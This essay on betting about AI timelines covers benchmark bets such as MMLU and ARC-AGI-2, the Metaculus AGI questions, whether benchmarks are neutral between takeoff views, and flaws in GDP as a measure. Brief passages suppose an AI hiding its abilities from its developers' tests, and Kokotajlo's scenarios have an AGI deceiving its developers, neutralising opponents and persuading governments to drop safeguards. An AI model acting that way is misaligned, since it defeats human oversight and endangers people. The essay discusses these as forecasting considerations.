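With four options, a score of 80% means the system can answer about 73% of the questions without guessing. With five, it would be 75%, so Barnett's slip about the number of options made almost no difference. Guessing inflates low scores much more. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, scored about 45% on MMLU, which corresponds to answering only 27% of the questions without guessing, and ordinary people's score of 35% corresponds to 13%. A bettor who reads 45% as "more than halfway to 80%" is overrating the system.

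A baseline is informative only if it comes from a serious attempt with a strong model. The 6.9% on MATH mainly reflected the weakness of GPT-2, though it looked like evidence that the test was very hard. Before relying on a baseline, bettors can run the best available model on a sample of the questions. They also need to know who set the human score, since experts and the general public score about 55 points apart on MMLU.

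The item on training runs illustrates the trend. If the computing used in the largest run doubles every six months, it grows 128-fold in three and a half years. If the price of computing also falls by 30% a year, the rate in Barnett and Besiroglu's terms for adjusting the cost of older runs, spending on the largest run grows by a factor of 128 × 0.7³·⁵ ≈ 37. That would take it from $27 million to $1 billion. Someone betting against $1 billion had to expect the trend to slow, or to know that the largest run still cost much less than $27 million. In a comment on Manifold, Barnett wrote that he had not realised that past trends implied he would lose unless progress slowed down a lot. The only other way he could see to avoid losing was for something odd to happen, such as developers no longer publishing results on these benchmarks.

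### ARC-AGI-2: from 4% to 95% in eighteen months

A new benchmark may not have a trend to extrapolate. ARC-AGI-2, for example, is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of small coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made it, looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the best AI systems scored about 4%.

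The other checks would not have suggested that the test was easy. Random guessing is almost useless when the answer is a whole grid. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, so the puzzles were solvable, and ordinary people averaged 60%. The baseline came from o3, then one of the strongest models, which scored 3.0% at its medium setting according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The one warning sign was that versions using more computing power failed to respond or ran out of time on most of the puzzles. The low scores were therefore weak evidence of what a model could do with more computing power and working software around it.

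In September 2026, OpenAI's results table listed a score of 95.0% on the benchmark. The benchmark had become saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high for it to distinguish between them. Metaculus forecasters now expect the highest score before 2027 to be 96.5%, with a 50% chance that it falls between 94.4% and 98.3%. The bottom of that range is below the score OpenAI has already reported, perhaps because some forecasters doubt that a developer's own figure will count. With scores this close to 100%, a few faulty puzzles or a dispute about who ran the test could decide a bet.

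A score of 4% therefore does not mean that a benchmark will last. Someone who bet in March 2025 that AI would stay below the human average of 60% until 2030 would have lost more than three years before the deadline. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by asking when AI will pass a threshold instead of whether it will do so by a fixed date. Even if AI passes the threshold early, the result still distinguishes forecasters who expected it soon from those who expected it later.

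### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus has asked for such dates since 2020, and it combines several tests so that one easy benchmark can't settle the matter alone. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is the older question. Its current title refers to "weakly general" AI. The harder question has its own set of tests, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for its own market. In both cases a single system has to meet all four requirements:

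| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person in conversation (a Turing test) | A test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Two hours with judges who ask difficult questions, using text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a pronoun is ambiguous without common sense | At least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
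| Mathematics or programming | As good as the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, with one attempt at each |
| Acting in an environment | Learning to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions |

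The system also has to be "unified", so developers can't just combine four specialised programs. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for instance, or report on its progress while it plays the game. A question can resolve through a demonstration or through a credible statement by the developers. The question's author and two AI experts vote on any dispute about weakly general AI, and a similar committee can resolve the question about general AI.

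In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 10 November 2027, and the median for general AI was June 2033. By June 2026, the medians were 23 June 2028 and February 2033. The latest medians, from October 2026, are 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. The median for general AI moved more than two years closer in about four months, after hardly changing in the previous seven. Forecasters remain very uncertain, with half of their probability for general AI between March 2028 and October 2036.

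For weakly general AI, the middle half of the probability begins on 23 September 2026, which has already passed. The forecast can include past dates because the question resolves to the day developers first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges approve it later. Forecasters therefore give about a one in four chance that such a system already exists and that somebody only has to show that it meets the requirements.

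The Metaculus questions require a system to pass every test, so the hardest or least convenient requirement determines the resolution date. If a system had an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it would have only a 41% chance of passing them all. In the 2022 bet, by contrast, Barnett and Besiroglu lost as soon as any two of seven events happened, so the easiest events mattered most.

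Forecasters disagree about which requirement that is. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the conversation test, because that is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against that date because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" rule. When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, which has passed without a resolution. The delay may be weak evidence about AI's abilities, since developers gain almost nothing by teaching their best model an Atari game from 1984 under Metaculus's conditions.

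The question about general AI has the same flaw as the MMLU item in the 2022 bet. It requires 75% in every subject, but a system that gave only true answers would score around 70% in virology. The required average of 90% is achievable, because errors affect only about 6.5% of the whole benchmark. Unless Metaculus allows for the faulty questions, a system could do everything the author intended and still fail to meet the criteria. The committee could vote to accept it anyway, so forecasters have to predict how strictly people will read the rules as well as how fast AI will improve.

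Another Metaculus forecast suggests that many forecasters do not expect the most powerful systems to arrive on the date they give for general AI. The median forecast is that the first superintelligent AI will follow weakly general AI by 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Adding medians is inexact, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the order makes sense if forecasters expect a superintelligent system to exist before one has been shown to assemble a model car, which the general AI question requires.

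## Whether benchmarks favour one view of takeoff

In a comment under Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, Barnett called benchmarks "fairly neutral markers between takeoff views". He wanted people who did not believe in a slow takeoff to be able to take the bet. His argument has three premises:

1. People who expect a fast takeoff think that AI will do well on benchmarks before AGI arrives.
2. People who expect a slow takeoff think so too.
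3. Only people who expect a slow takeoff have to believe that AI will have large economic effects before AGI.

If all three are true, both camps can bet on benchmarks. A bet on economic effects would be unfair to someone who expects AGI within a few years and a fast takeoff, because that person could be right about the date and still lose.

### Whether the premises are true

Both camps seem to expect high scores. In 2025 two groups with opposed forecasts compared their views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* describes AI that automates AI research and soon afterwards transforms the world. *AI as Normal Technology* expects gradual growth like that which followed electricity or the internet. Both groups thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports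 for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also agreed that before AGI, industries would hand over tasks to AI slowly, as they became convinced that it was reliable. The *AI 2027* group therefore expected very high scores together with modest economic effects, the combination that Barnett had attributed to believers in a fast takeoff.

A fast takeoff does not require large economic effects beforehand, but it does not rule out a large AI industry either. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed a world in which AI was "a pretty big deal" ten years later but AGI had not arrived. Yudkowsky said this would surprise him only mildly. He could imagine self-driving cars on the road, much better programming assistants, and AI companions as a hundred-billion-dollar business.

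Some people who expect gradual technical progress also doubt that it will make anyone much richer. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* points out that governments might keep even very strong AI tools from changing housing or medicine. That world would not count as a slow takeoff under the definition used here, so it does not contradict the premise. But a bet on economic effects also depends on what each side thinks about regulation.

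### Holding the date of AGI fixed

Barnett did not define "neutral". A useful definition has to hold the date of AGI fixed, because people who expect a slower takeoff usually expect a later AGI as well. A milestone is neutral if

P(milestone by the deadline | AGI in year *T*, fast takeoff) ≈ P(milestone by the deadline | AGI in year *T*, slow takeoff),

where the vertical bar means "given".

Without a fixed date, a perfectly neutral milestone can look biased. Suppose that a milestone has a 95% chance of happening by 2029 if AGI comes soon and a 50% chance if it comes late, however sudden the takeoff. Someone who expects a fast takeoff gives a 60% chance to an early AGI, and someone who expects a slow one gives 30%. Their overall forecasts for the milestone are

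- fast takeoff: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%;
- slow takeoff: 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%.

The difference comes entirely from their timelines. If the milestone happens, an observer should shift slightly (about 0.3 bits) towards the person who expects a fast takeoff, but only because AGI now looks closer.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028, and asks how quickly physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft, would advance around that time. On the fast view, AI improves itself enormously within months while physical technology changes little, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months or even days. On the slow view, AI can speed up its own development that much only after it has also automated the physical work that development requires,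 so people would see signs in the physical world before 2028.

She adds in a footnote that AI's cognitive abilities would grow rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029 even under the fast view. That supports Barnett, since benchmark scores would then rise steadily under both views.

His argument still has a gap, because the premises are about what happens before AGI, while a bet is about what happens before a deadline. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff expects AI to pass some benchmark one year before AGI. If AGI comes in 2032, AI passes the benchmark in 2031. This satisfies the first premise, because AI did well on the benchmark before AGI arrived, but anyone who bet that it would pass by 2029 has lost. Barnett therefore also needs to assume that, on both views, AI will pass the benchmark early enough before AGI to meet the deadline.

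### What a lost bet would reveal

The following numbers are invented. Two people expect AGI in 2032, one after a fast takeoff and one after a slow takeoff. Someone else expects it after 2050. Each gives a probability for two events by the end of 2029:

| | AGI in 2032, fast takeoff | AGI in 2032, slow takeoff | AGI after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a benchmark milestone | 90% | 95% | 40% |
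| AI revenue reaches $1 trillion in a year | 20% | 80% | 10% |

The benchmark is nearly neutral between the two people who expect AGI in 2032. If AI reaches the milestone, the likelihood ratio is 95/90, which is less than 0.1 bits in favour of a slow takeoff. If AI misses it, the ratio is 10/5, or one bit in favour of a fast takeoff, but both people consider a miss unlikely. Whoever is right can therefore expect to gain only 0.02 to 0.03 bits from the benchmark. Revenue provides two bits of evidence for one view or the other whichever way it turns out, and whoever is right can expect to gain 1.2 bits.

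Suppose two people expect AGI in 2032, one with a fast takeoff and the other with a slow one. Both bet that AI will reach the benchmark milestone, against someone who expects AGI after 2050, and AI misses it. The person who expected a fast takeoff had given a miss a 10% chance, the person who expected a slow takeoff had given it 5%, and the winner had given it 60%. The miss therefore lowers the odds of AGI in 2032, relative to AGI after 2050, by a factor of 6 if takeoff would be fast and 12 if it would be slow, so both losers have good reason to change their timelines.

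If they had bet on revenue and it had stayed below $1 trillion, the factor would be 90/20 = 4.5 for a slow takeoff but only 90/80 ≈ 1.1 for a fast one. The person who expects a fast takeoff would have lost the bet after giving that outcome an 80% chance. Onlookers would probably mistake the loss for a refutation of AGI in 2032.

Besides being neutral, the milestone for a bet on timelines has to be one that people who expect AGI at different dates disagree about, as they do in the table. In Asterisk, everyone in both groups expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, even though the groups disagreed about AGI. The three *AI 2027* authors had medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that does virtually everything at least as well as top humans, while the other group did not expect it any time soon. A bet between them on saturation would have provided almost no evidence about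 when AGI will arrive.

### Sudden and uneven progress

A commenter told Barnett that several of his milestones would work less well if AI improved in jumps, or if it mastered some tasks long before others. The commenter cited PaLM, a large language model from Google. Its scores on individual tasks had jumped at different model sizes, but averaging 24 tasks into one benchmark hid this. The commenter thought that just before AGI, a system might score 99%, 40%, 98% and 80% on four tasks. A part of the network that had developed for one task could then prove useful for the task with the low score, and that score would rise suddenly.

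Those four scores average 79%. Such a system would fail a test like the 2022 bet's requirement of 80% in every MMLU subject, even though it was on the verge of AGI.

In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said it would not badly contradict his view if the technology that ended the world produced no big jump on existing tasks at first, but spread to less popular tasks on which it improved much faster. In that case, well-known benchmarks might give little warning. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view implied that AI would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better, whereas he expected it to move slowly through the human range on many tasks.

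Barnett could reply that AI that jumps past a threshold has still passed it. Jumps shorten the time between passing the threshold and AGI, but bettors can compensate by setting the threshold well below AGI, requiring an average score across subjects instead of a minimum score in each, and not setting the deadline too early. Many people who expect a fast takeoff do not expect jumps in ability. *AI 2027* predicts continuous progress that speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research.

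This is the most serious objection to Barnett's claim, because his argument depends on the assumption about timing that it disputes. A benchmark milestone with an early deadline favours slow takeoff over Yudkowsky's view. If two people expect AGI on the same date, the one who expects a slow takeoff will be more confident that AI will reach the milestone in time.

### Robots and self-driving cars

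Two of the seven milestones in 2022 required machines to act in the physical world. Several critics thought AI could become dangerous before it reached those two, though one of them still thought it more likely than not that AI would reach both first.

Regulation also complicates driving as a benchmark, because it can delay cars that are already technically possible. Yudkowsky said that the company whose AI ends the world will be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but that regulators would have needed a few more years to approve it. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was serious when he said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

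The terms of the bet partly avoided this problem, since they required Tesla to report a low enough error rate but didn't require government approval or sales. Still, the two physical milestones favour slow takeoff, because someone who expects AI to take over through computer networks has less reason to expect either one before AGI than someone who expects AI to take over one kind of work after another.

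The two physical milestones do not distort the whole bet very much, because any two of the seven were enough. Suppose that, for a given AGI date, the milestones are independent and the other five each have a 50% chance whether takeoff is slow or fast. Suppose the two physical ones each have a 50% chance if takeoff is slow, but only 10% if it is fast. The chance of meeting at least two is then about 94% with a slow takeoff and 84% with a fast one. If the bet had required all seven, meeting them would have been 25 times as likely with a slow takeoff as with a fast one. A person who expects a fast takeoff should therefore check how the terms combine the milestones, as well as what the milestones are.

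### Systems that stay inside laboratories

A model can exist for months before anyone outside the company sees its scores. OpenAI had GPT-4 by August 2022, tested and adjusted it, and released it in March 2023. When this became known, commenters under the bet argued over whether the seven months counted as a deliberate slowdown. The delay also matters for neutrality, because its effect depends on how fast takeoff is. If AI goes from the milestone to AGI in less than a year, a seven-month delay could use up most of the time in which the result could have settled a bet, whereas it would make little difference if that took years.

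Yudkowsky expects the gap to be large because he thinks the AI that matters will be a prototype far ahead of anything on sale. Its developers may avoid demonstrating abilities that would attract unwelcome attention. The system may also hide some of its abilities if it can, in which case even the developers' own tests would understate them.

Developers sometimes announce results for unreleased models, as OpenAI did with its 2025 olympiad score, because good scores are good publicity. Most of the 2022 terms required public evidence of a result, not a public release of the system. Secrecy also delays economic indicators at least as much as benchmarks, since customers cannot pay for a model they cannot use. The objection therefore applies to almost every public measure and does not favour economic ones. Bettors can reduce the problem by agreeing to count credible results for unreleased models,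 but they can do nothing about a system that nobody outside the company has heard of.

### Who picks the tests

One critic complained that "none of your benchmarks are FOOMy". FOOM is slang for AI that improves itself extremely quickly. The critic suggested a different milestone, in which at least one company has an AI that writes essential algorithms, possibly with people checking them before use.

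This suggestion might not suit believers in a fast takeoff, though it sounds as if it would. Christiano said in 2021 that he expected AI to automate AI research gradually before the end of the world. Yudkowsky thought AI doing all of that research sounded like something that happens only afterwards. He would not be surprised by a powerful prototype that nobody had used to automate much research, whether because earlier versions had not been good enough or because large companies had not adopted them. If both had assumed the same AGI date, Christiano might well have given the critic's milestone a higher probability than Yudkowsky would.

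The 2022 bet's item on training runs measured spending rather than benchmark performance. Christiano's view predicts rapidly growing investment in AI before AGI. Yudkowsky thought investment would grow that way only if AI could make huge profits despite regulation. An item about spending therefore favours the slow-takeoff view, perhaps only slightly at $1 billion and much more at higher sums.

Even a list made up entirely of benchmarks reflects a choice of tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that benchmarks favour tasks that are precisely specified, automatically graded, easy to optimise for, and quick and cheap to run. Benchmarks can therefore overstate or understate what AI can do in practice. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* finds that the easier a task is to benchmark, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work. AI will complete a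 list of short, tidy tasks earlier than a list of long, messy ones. Either list can still be neutral between takeoff views, provided that both camps expect the same delay.

Barnett's best defence is that he invited anyone who disliked his list to suggest another. A more reliable safeguard is to ask someone from each camp how probable each item is if AGI arrives in a stated year, and to drop the items on which their answers are far apart. Not all benchmarks are neutral, but some probably are when paired with particular deadlines.

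### The same milestone, two interpretations

People can agree on how likely a milestone is but disagree completely about what it would mean. Barnett claimed there was a "huge gap" between benchmarks and the economy. He pointed out that AI had been doing well on many benchmarks since 2012, and that each time it mastered one, somebody usually invented a slightly harder one.

One of his critics thought that solving any of the tasks without gaming the test would be significant evidence that AGI was not many years away. A solution would come only 14 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. The critic argued that a system that could invent a method for a new mathematics problem could probably apply that ability to other things, including AI research. The critic also argued that evolution had produced human intelligence from ancestors who could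 not have solved an olympiad problem, so AI might not need to reach human level before it could help build something smarter.

This type of disagreement can make a milestone less neutral, depending on the deadline. Suppose Ann expects AGI three years after a milestone and Ben expects it ten years after. If both expect AGI in 2040, Ann expects the milestone in 2037 and Ben expects it in 2030. Both would then expect AI to reach the milestone by 2038, so a bet with that deadline is neutral, but only Ben would expect AI to reach it by 2035.

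If AI reaches the milestone in 2030, Ann will expect AGI in 2033, and Ben will still expect it in 2040. They would have agreed that the milestone was almost certain by 2038, but reaching it leaves their AGI forecasts seven years apart. Barnett's claim of neutrality is about whether AI will reach a milestone by a deadline, and it does not imply that people on both sides will learn the same thing when it does.

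In Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team disagreed with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, about how well benchmarks measure practical usefulness. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that benchmarks are poor measures of the work they are supposed to represent. They think an AI that fixes the software problems in a test better than any human might still be unable to replace software engineers, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team agrees that there is an important gap between scores and practical usefulness but thinks it is smaller. They treat some tests, such as RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

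People with long experience of AI still disagree. On an Epoch AI podcast, Barnett and his colleague Ege Erdil discussed when AI would cause substantial economic growth. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15 more years and Erdil at least 30 to 35. They disagreed mainly about how to interpret AI's uneven progress across abilities, especially whether acting as an independent agent is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence.

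### Measures that separate the two views

A dispute about takeoff needs a measure to which people with different takeoff views give clearly different probabilities, assuming the same AGI date. Revenue meets this condition in the invented example, where the probabilities are 20% and 80%. According to Cotra, progress in physical technology would also meet it, because only people who expect a slow takeoff predict visible acceleration before AI can do all of a scientist's intellectual work. Christiano hoped to use AI's economic value, but Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold back even very capable systems, which ruled out many of the easy bets.

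Other people have had similar trouble. The discussion behind the Asterisk article began with a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future. They concluded that researchers should develop measures that would show in advance which of the two futures is coming. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more systematic search by 22 people. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The participants worked together to find the near-term questions on which this disagreement most depended. Their dispute was about danger, not takeoff, but settling a dispute about takeoff requires the same kind of search.

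Benchmarks might also distinguish between views of takeoff if the bet is about how scores rise instead of whether they pass a threshold. During the 2021 debate, Cotra suggested choosing a basket of performance measures and betting on how many would rise above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed that his dispute with Christiano would be easier to see across many benchmarks. But he worried about how they would define a break in a trend, and he expected both of them to look up the existing trends and make the same forecasts.

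Barnett's argument is sound if limited to suitable milestones and deadlines. Such a milestone works for a bet on timelines because, for a given date of AGI, a person's view of takeoff hardly changes how likely they think the milestone is. The result therefore cannot settle a dispute about takeoff, except indirectly, as evidence that AGI will come early or late. Barnett designed his bet to be fair to both camps and lost it. Afterwards he wrote that he was much more impressed with current AI but that his fundamental model had not changed. He still thought that regulation, war or other setbacks could cause a long delay between very impressive software and a transformed world, and no milestone on his list could have shown that he was wrong about that.

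## Using economic growth, employment and interest rates

A bet on economic growth could have tested Barnett's belief that AI software will become impressive long before it transforms the world. When people call AI transformative, they usually mean that it changes how most people live and work, and a change that large should show up in national output or employment. An AI company can raise a benchmark score by training a model on similar questions, but it can raise a country's growth rate only by making something that firms across the economy find useful. Output also has no maximum, so it can't become saturated as a benchmark can.

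Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI, as quoted by Kokotajlo, is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere that was profitable. With growth at about 3% a year, that means about 30%. If firms were slow to adopt the software, it could meet the definition while growth was still 3%. Bettors would then need a judge to estimate how fast the economy would have grown if firms had used it wherever it was profitable.

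On Epoch AI's podcast, Ege Erdil chose an event that is easier to check, asking when US or world growth would exceed 5% a year for several years in a row. He put this 30 to 35 years away, and Barnett put it 10 to 15 years away. Requiring several years rules out rebounds unrelated to AI, such as the one in 2021, when US output grew by about 6% as the country recovered from the pandemic. Barnett thought growth of 30% might take around 20 years, partly because he gave it only a 70% to 80% chance even after AI had reached human level.

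### Kokotajlo's argument that growth may come too late

In 2020, Kokotajlo argued that people who worry about AI should not use world output to date its arrival or to measure takeoff. His argument about dates has four premises:

1. What matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be the day a dangerous system finishes training, or it could come years earlier.
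2. Faster growth would be an effect of AI, since nothing else is likely to speed up the world economy in the next twenty years. It will therefore come some time after AI gains the abilities that raise growth.
3. A point of no return would also follow from certain abilities, but they may be different ones.
4. The delay between having the abilities and seeing the effect may also be different.

If so, growth and the point of no return could come years apart, in either order. Kokotajlo does not claim to know the order, but he thinks there is a good chance that the point of no return comes first. He also thinks that anyone who expects the two to coincide has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match.

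He gives several reasons why growth might be the slower of the two. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run could still be worth having as the secret adviser of a political faction, but it could not replace ordinary workers until it became cheaper than they are. Speeding up the world economy also requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take longer than seizing power. Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. An AI might not even need to conquer anything if it could persuade governments to ignore the few people calling for more safeguards, because it could then take its time. Rival powers might also keep their best systems off the market, which would keep growth low even though the technology to raise it existed.

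People had told Kokotajlo that if he gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, he should give nearly the same chance to world growth reaching 8% a year by 2025. Growth in 2025 was far below 8%. If his argument is right, that is only weak evidence about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2032.

His argument about takeoff uses a different definition from Christiano's. He calls a takeoff slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, there are smaller accidents to learn from, many different AI systems and projects, widespread alarm and a lot of rapid change. He describes two scenarios in which this definition and the one based on output give opposite answers:

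- **Slow takeoff, sudden growth.** New technology takes years to spread widely enough to affect world output. An AGI that deceives its developers needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. By then everybody is alarmed about AI, because weaker systems have been very profitable and some have failed in public. World growth stays at 3% until after the point of no return, and then goes to 300% without stopping at 30%.
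- **Fast takeoff, gradual growth.** A government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds an AGI by scaling up existing designs. It costs $10,000 per hour of thought, too much to change the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Growth picks up gradually as costs fall and restrictions loosen, and world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

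His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse this. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850.

One commenter used population as a stand-in for output and objected that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, while world population growth doubled from 0.09% to 0.18% a year. Kokotajlo replied that an observer would have noticed the change only around 1700, after the point of no return had passed. But he conceded that the example supported his argument less than he had thought, and that the output of the leading countries is a better measure than world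 output.

Kokotajlo also answers objections to his argument. One is that every proxy is imperfect and economic output is at least concrete. He replies that he would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than a precise definition of the wrong one. That is reasonable for someone thinking about risk, but two bettors can't settle a bet that rests on a vague definition. Another objection is that profitable uses of AI will surely come before the point of no return, so forecasters could use the market value of AI companies. He agrees that this would be significantly better than using output.

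The third objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a catastrophe, so growth should speed up first. He answers that growth might speed up only after AI had automated perhaps 30% of human tasks, and those tasks could easily be enough to cause a point of no return. The 30% is a guess, so this reply shows only that his order of events is possible. His argument also depends on the first premise. Someone who wants to know when AI will make people richer, and doesn't expect to lose control of it, can treat growth as the outcome itself.

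### Christiano's offer to Yudkowsky

Christiano was willing to bet on economic growth, and in a comment under his 2022 post about the olympiad he gave more than a 25% chance that the economy would grow by over 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. For those years to count, both men would have to find the accounting plausible and agree that automation had caused the growth, rather than something like recovery from a pandemic. Four such years could raise output by as little as 46% (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), well short of the doubling in his definition of a slow takeoff.

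At 25%, Christiano would stake $1 against every $3 from Yudkowsky. If the growth came, Christiano would collect in a prosperous world. Yudkowsky could win in two ways, and neither is much use to him:

- AI might have little effect on the economy until the 2040s. The last possible run of four years begins in 2041, so he might have to wait until the end of that year to be sure of winning. Anyone who thought AI would never amount to much would win the same bet.
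- AI might take off suddenly, as he expects. He would then be right about takeoff, but would have almost no time to spend the money.

Christiano tried to make an earlier payment possible. Yudkowsky would win as soon as it was clear that no time was left for four years of fast growth, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He would also win if AI had become so good at AI research that the end was obviously close. Christiano found even this unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky would still collect only just before the end, under rather arbitrary conditions. A later deadline would have raised Christiano's probability but made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

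The bet would have been more informative than the olympiad bet. Suppose Yudkowsky had given the growth a 5% chance, compared with Christiano's 25%. If the growth occurred, Christiano would gain log₂(25/5), or about 2.3 bits, and if it didn't, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(95/75), or about 0.3 bits. A bet on growth distinguishes the two views of takeoff much better than a bet on a benchmark does, but for the same reason it is a poor way to bet on dates.

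### What output figures leave out

Even if both sides accept growth as the measure, they have to agree on how to calculate it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of a quarter's output about a month after the quarter ends. It revises the figure twice in the following two months, and again in later annual updates. Revisions of a few tenths of a percentage point don't matter if growth is 30%, but they could decide a bet on whether growth exceeds 5%.

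Statisticians measure real growth by valuing the goods of different years at the same prices, and the result depends on which prices they use. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, gives an example with two goods. In the first year, people buy 3 units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to $0.10, and people buy 15 units of brass but still buy 3 units of apples.

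- At the old prices, output rises from $6 to $18, or threefold.
- At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, or by 36%.

The new prices give a much lower figure because brass has become so cheap that a fivefold increase in its quantity adds little to the total. AI could make anything it automates similarly cheap. Wentworth concludes that real output mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. Even after a huge jump in AI, he argues, growth would look smooth in hindsight, because whatever had stayed expensive would dominate the figures.

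This overstates the problem for US figures. Since 1996 the Bureau has used chain-weighting, which compares each pair of neighbouring periods using the prices of both and then links the results. It takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, so measured output in the example roughly doubles (√(3 × 1.36) ≈ 2). A good therefore still adds to measured growth while its price is falling quickly. Wentworth acknowledges this method, but thinks his conclusion still holds over long periods.

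One commenter thought the low weight was correct anyway, because an extra transistor today does much less for anybody than one did in 1960, when it helped to run a bank or plan a moon mission. But the commenter also described a case in which growth figures would mislead, a pill that gives people 30 more years of health. The pill would add a lot to measured growth if it started out expensive and slowly became cheaper, but little if it was sold very cheaply from the first day. Measured output might even fall in the second case, as people stopped paying for other health care.

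Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that no choice of prices can fully solve this. The growth of real consumption is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by the share of spending on each:

*g* = *σ*₁*g*₁ + *σ*₂*g*₂ + …

He imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by only 1% a year. Once people spend 60% of their money on quartets, measured growth is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%, and it keeps falling towards 1% as that share rises. People have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and music as well, but measured growth is lower. If the quartets then disappeared, measured output would end up lower than if nobody had invented them, even though people would be consuming exactly the same things.

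In a 2025 interview with Epoch AI, he said that "real GDP is not a quantity". It behaves like one only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions no matter how rich they become.

Economists often say that work only people can do will hold back growth after AI has automated the rest. New goods could also hold back growth, even if machines did all the work. Trammell (2025) showed in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that growth can slow while productive capacity accelerates. In an extreme version from 2026, one good after another becomes free and unlimited, but measured growth never changes because people keep moving their spending to newer goods that are still scarce.

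Trammell thinks full automation will probably happen, and that growth could then be enormous, because robots that build robots could multiply very quickly. But he gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently limits growth before it has risen more than tenfold. If nothing does, he sees a one in four chance that growth still peaks at less than ten times today's rate. Together that makes

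1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

An economist who expects machines to do everything sees only a 50% chance that measured growth will ever rise more than tenfold, which is roughly the increase in Cotra's definition. Someone who shares his view of AI could easily lose a bet on 30% growth.

Going back to fixed prices would not help. If somebody turned the oceans into orange juice, output measured at last year's juice prices would rise enormously, though hardly anyone's life would change. Trammell thinks the right replacement depends on the question, and suggests energy consumption for measuring how fast people use up natural resources. He tentatively accepts real growth as a measure of how quickly the world seems to be changing. These problems matter most over decades and for very high thresholds. They affect a bet on whether US growth will exceed 5% for a few years less, though free software and sudden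 price cuts could still make measured growth too low.

### Bets on unemployment

Vasco Grilo, who offers bets of up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, has suggested unemployment as a measure. Another forum user had offered him a bet on whether AI could do the work of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. Grilo declined, partly because the $50,000 stake was too large for him and partly because he agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by then, doubting only that this would lead to explosive growth. He asked instead whether the other user expected much higher unemployment in 2027. Grilo put the chance that the US rate would exceed 8% that year, up from 4% in 2024, at less than one in three.

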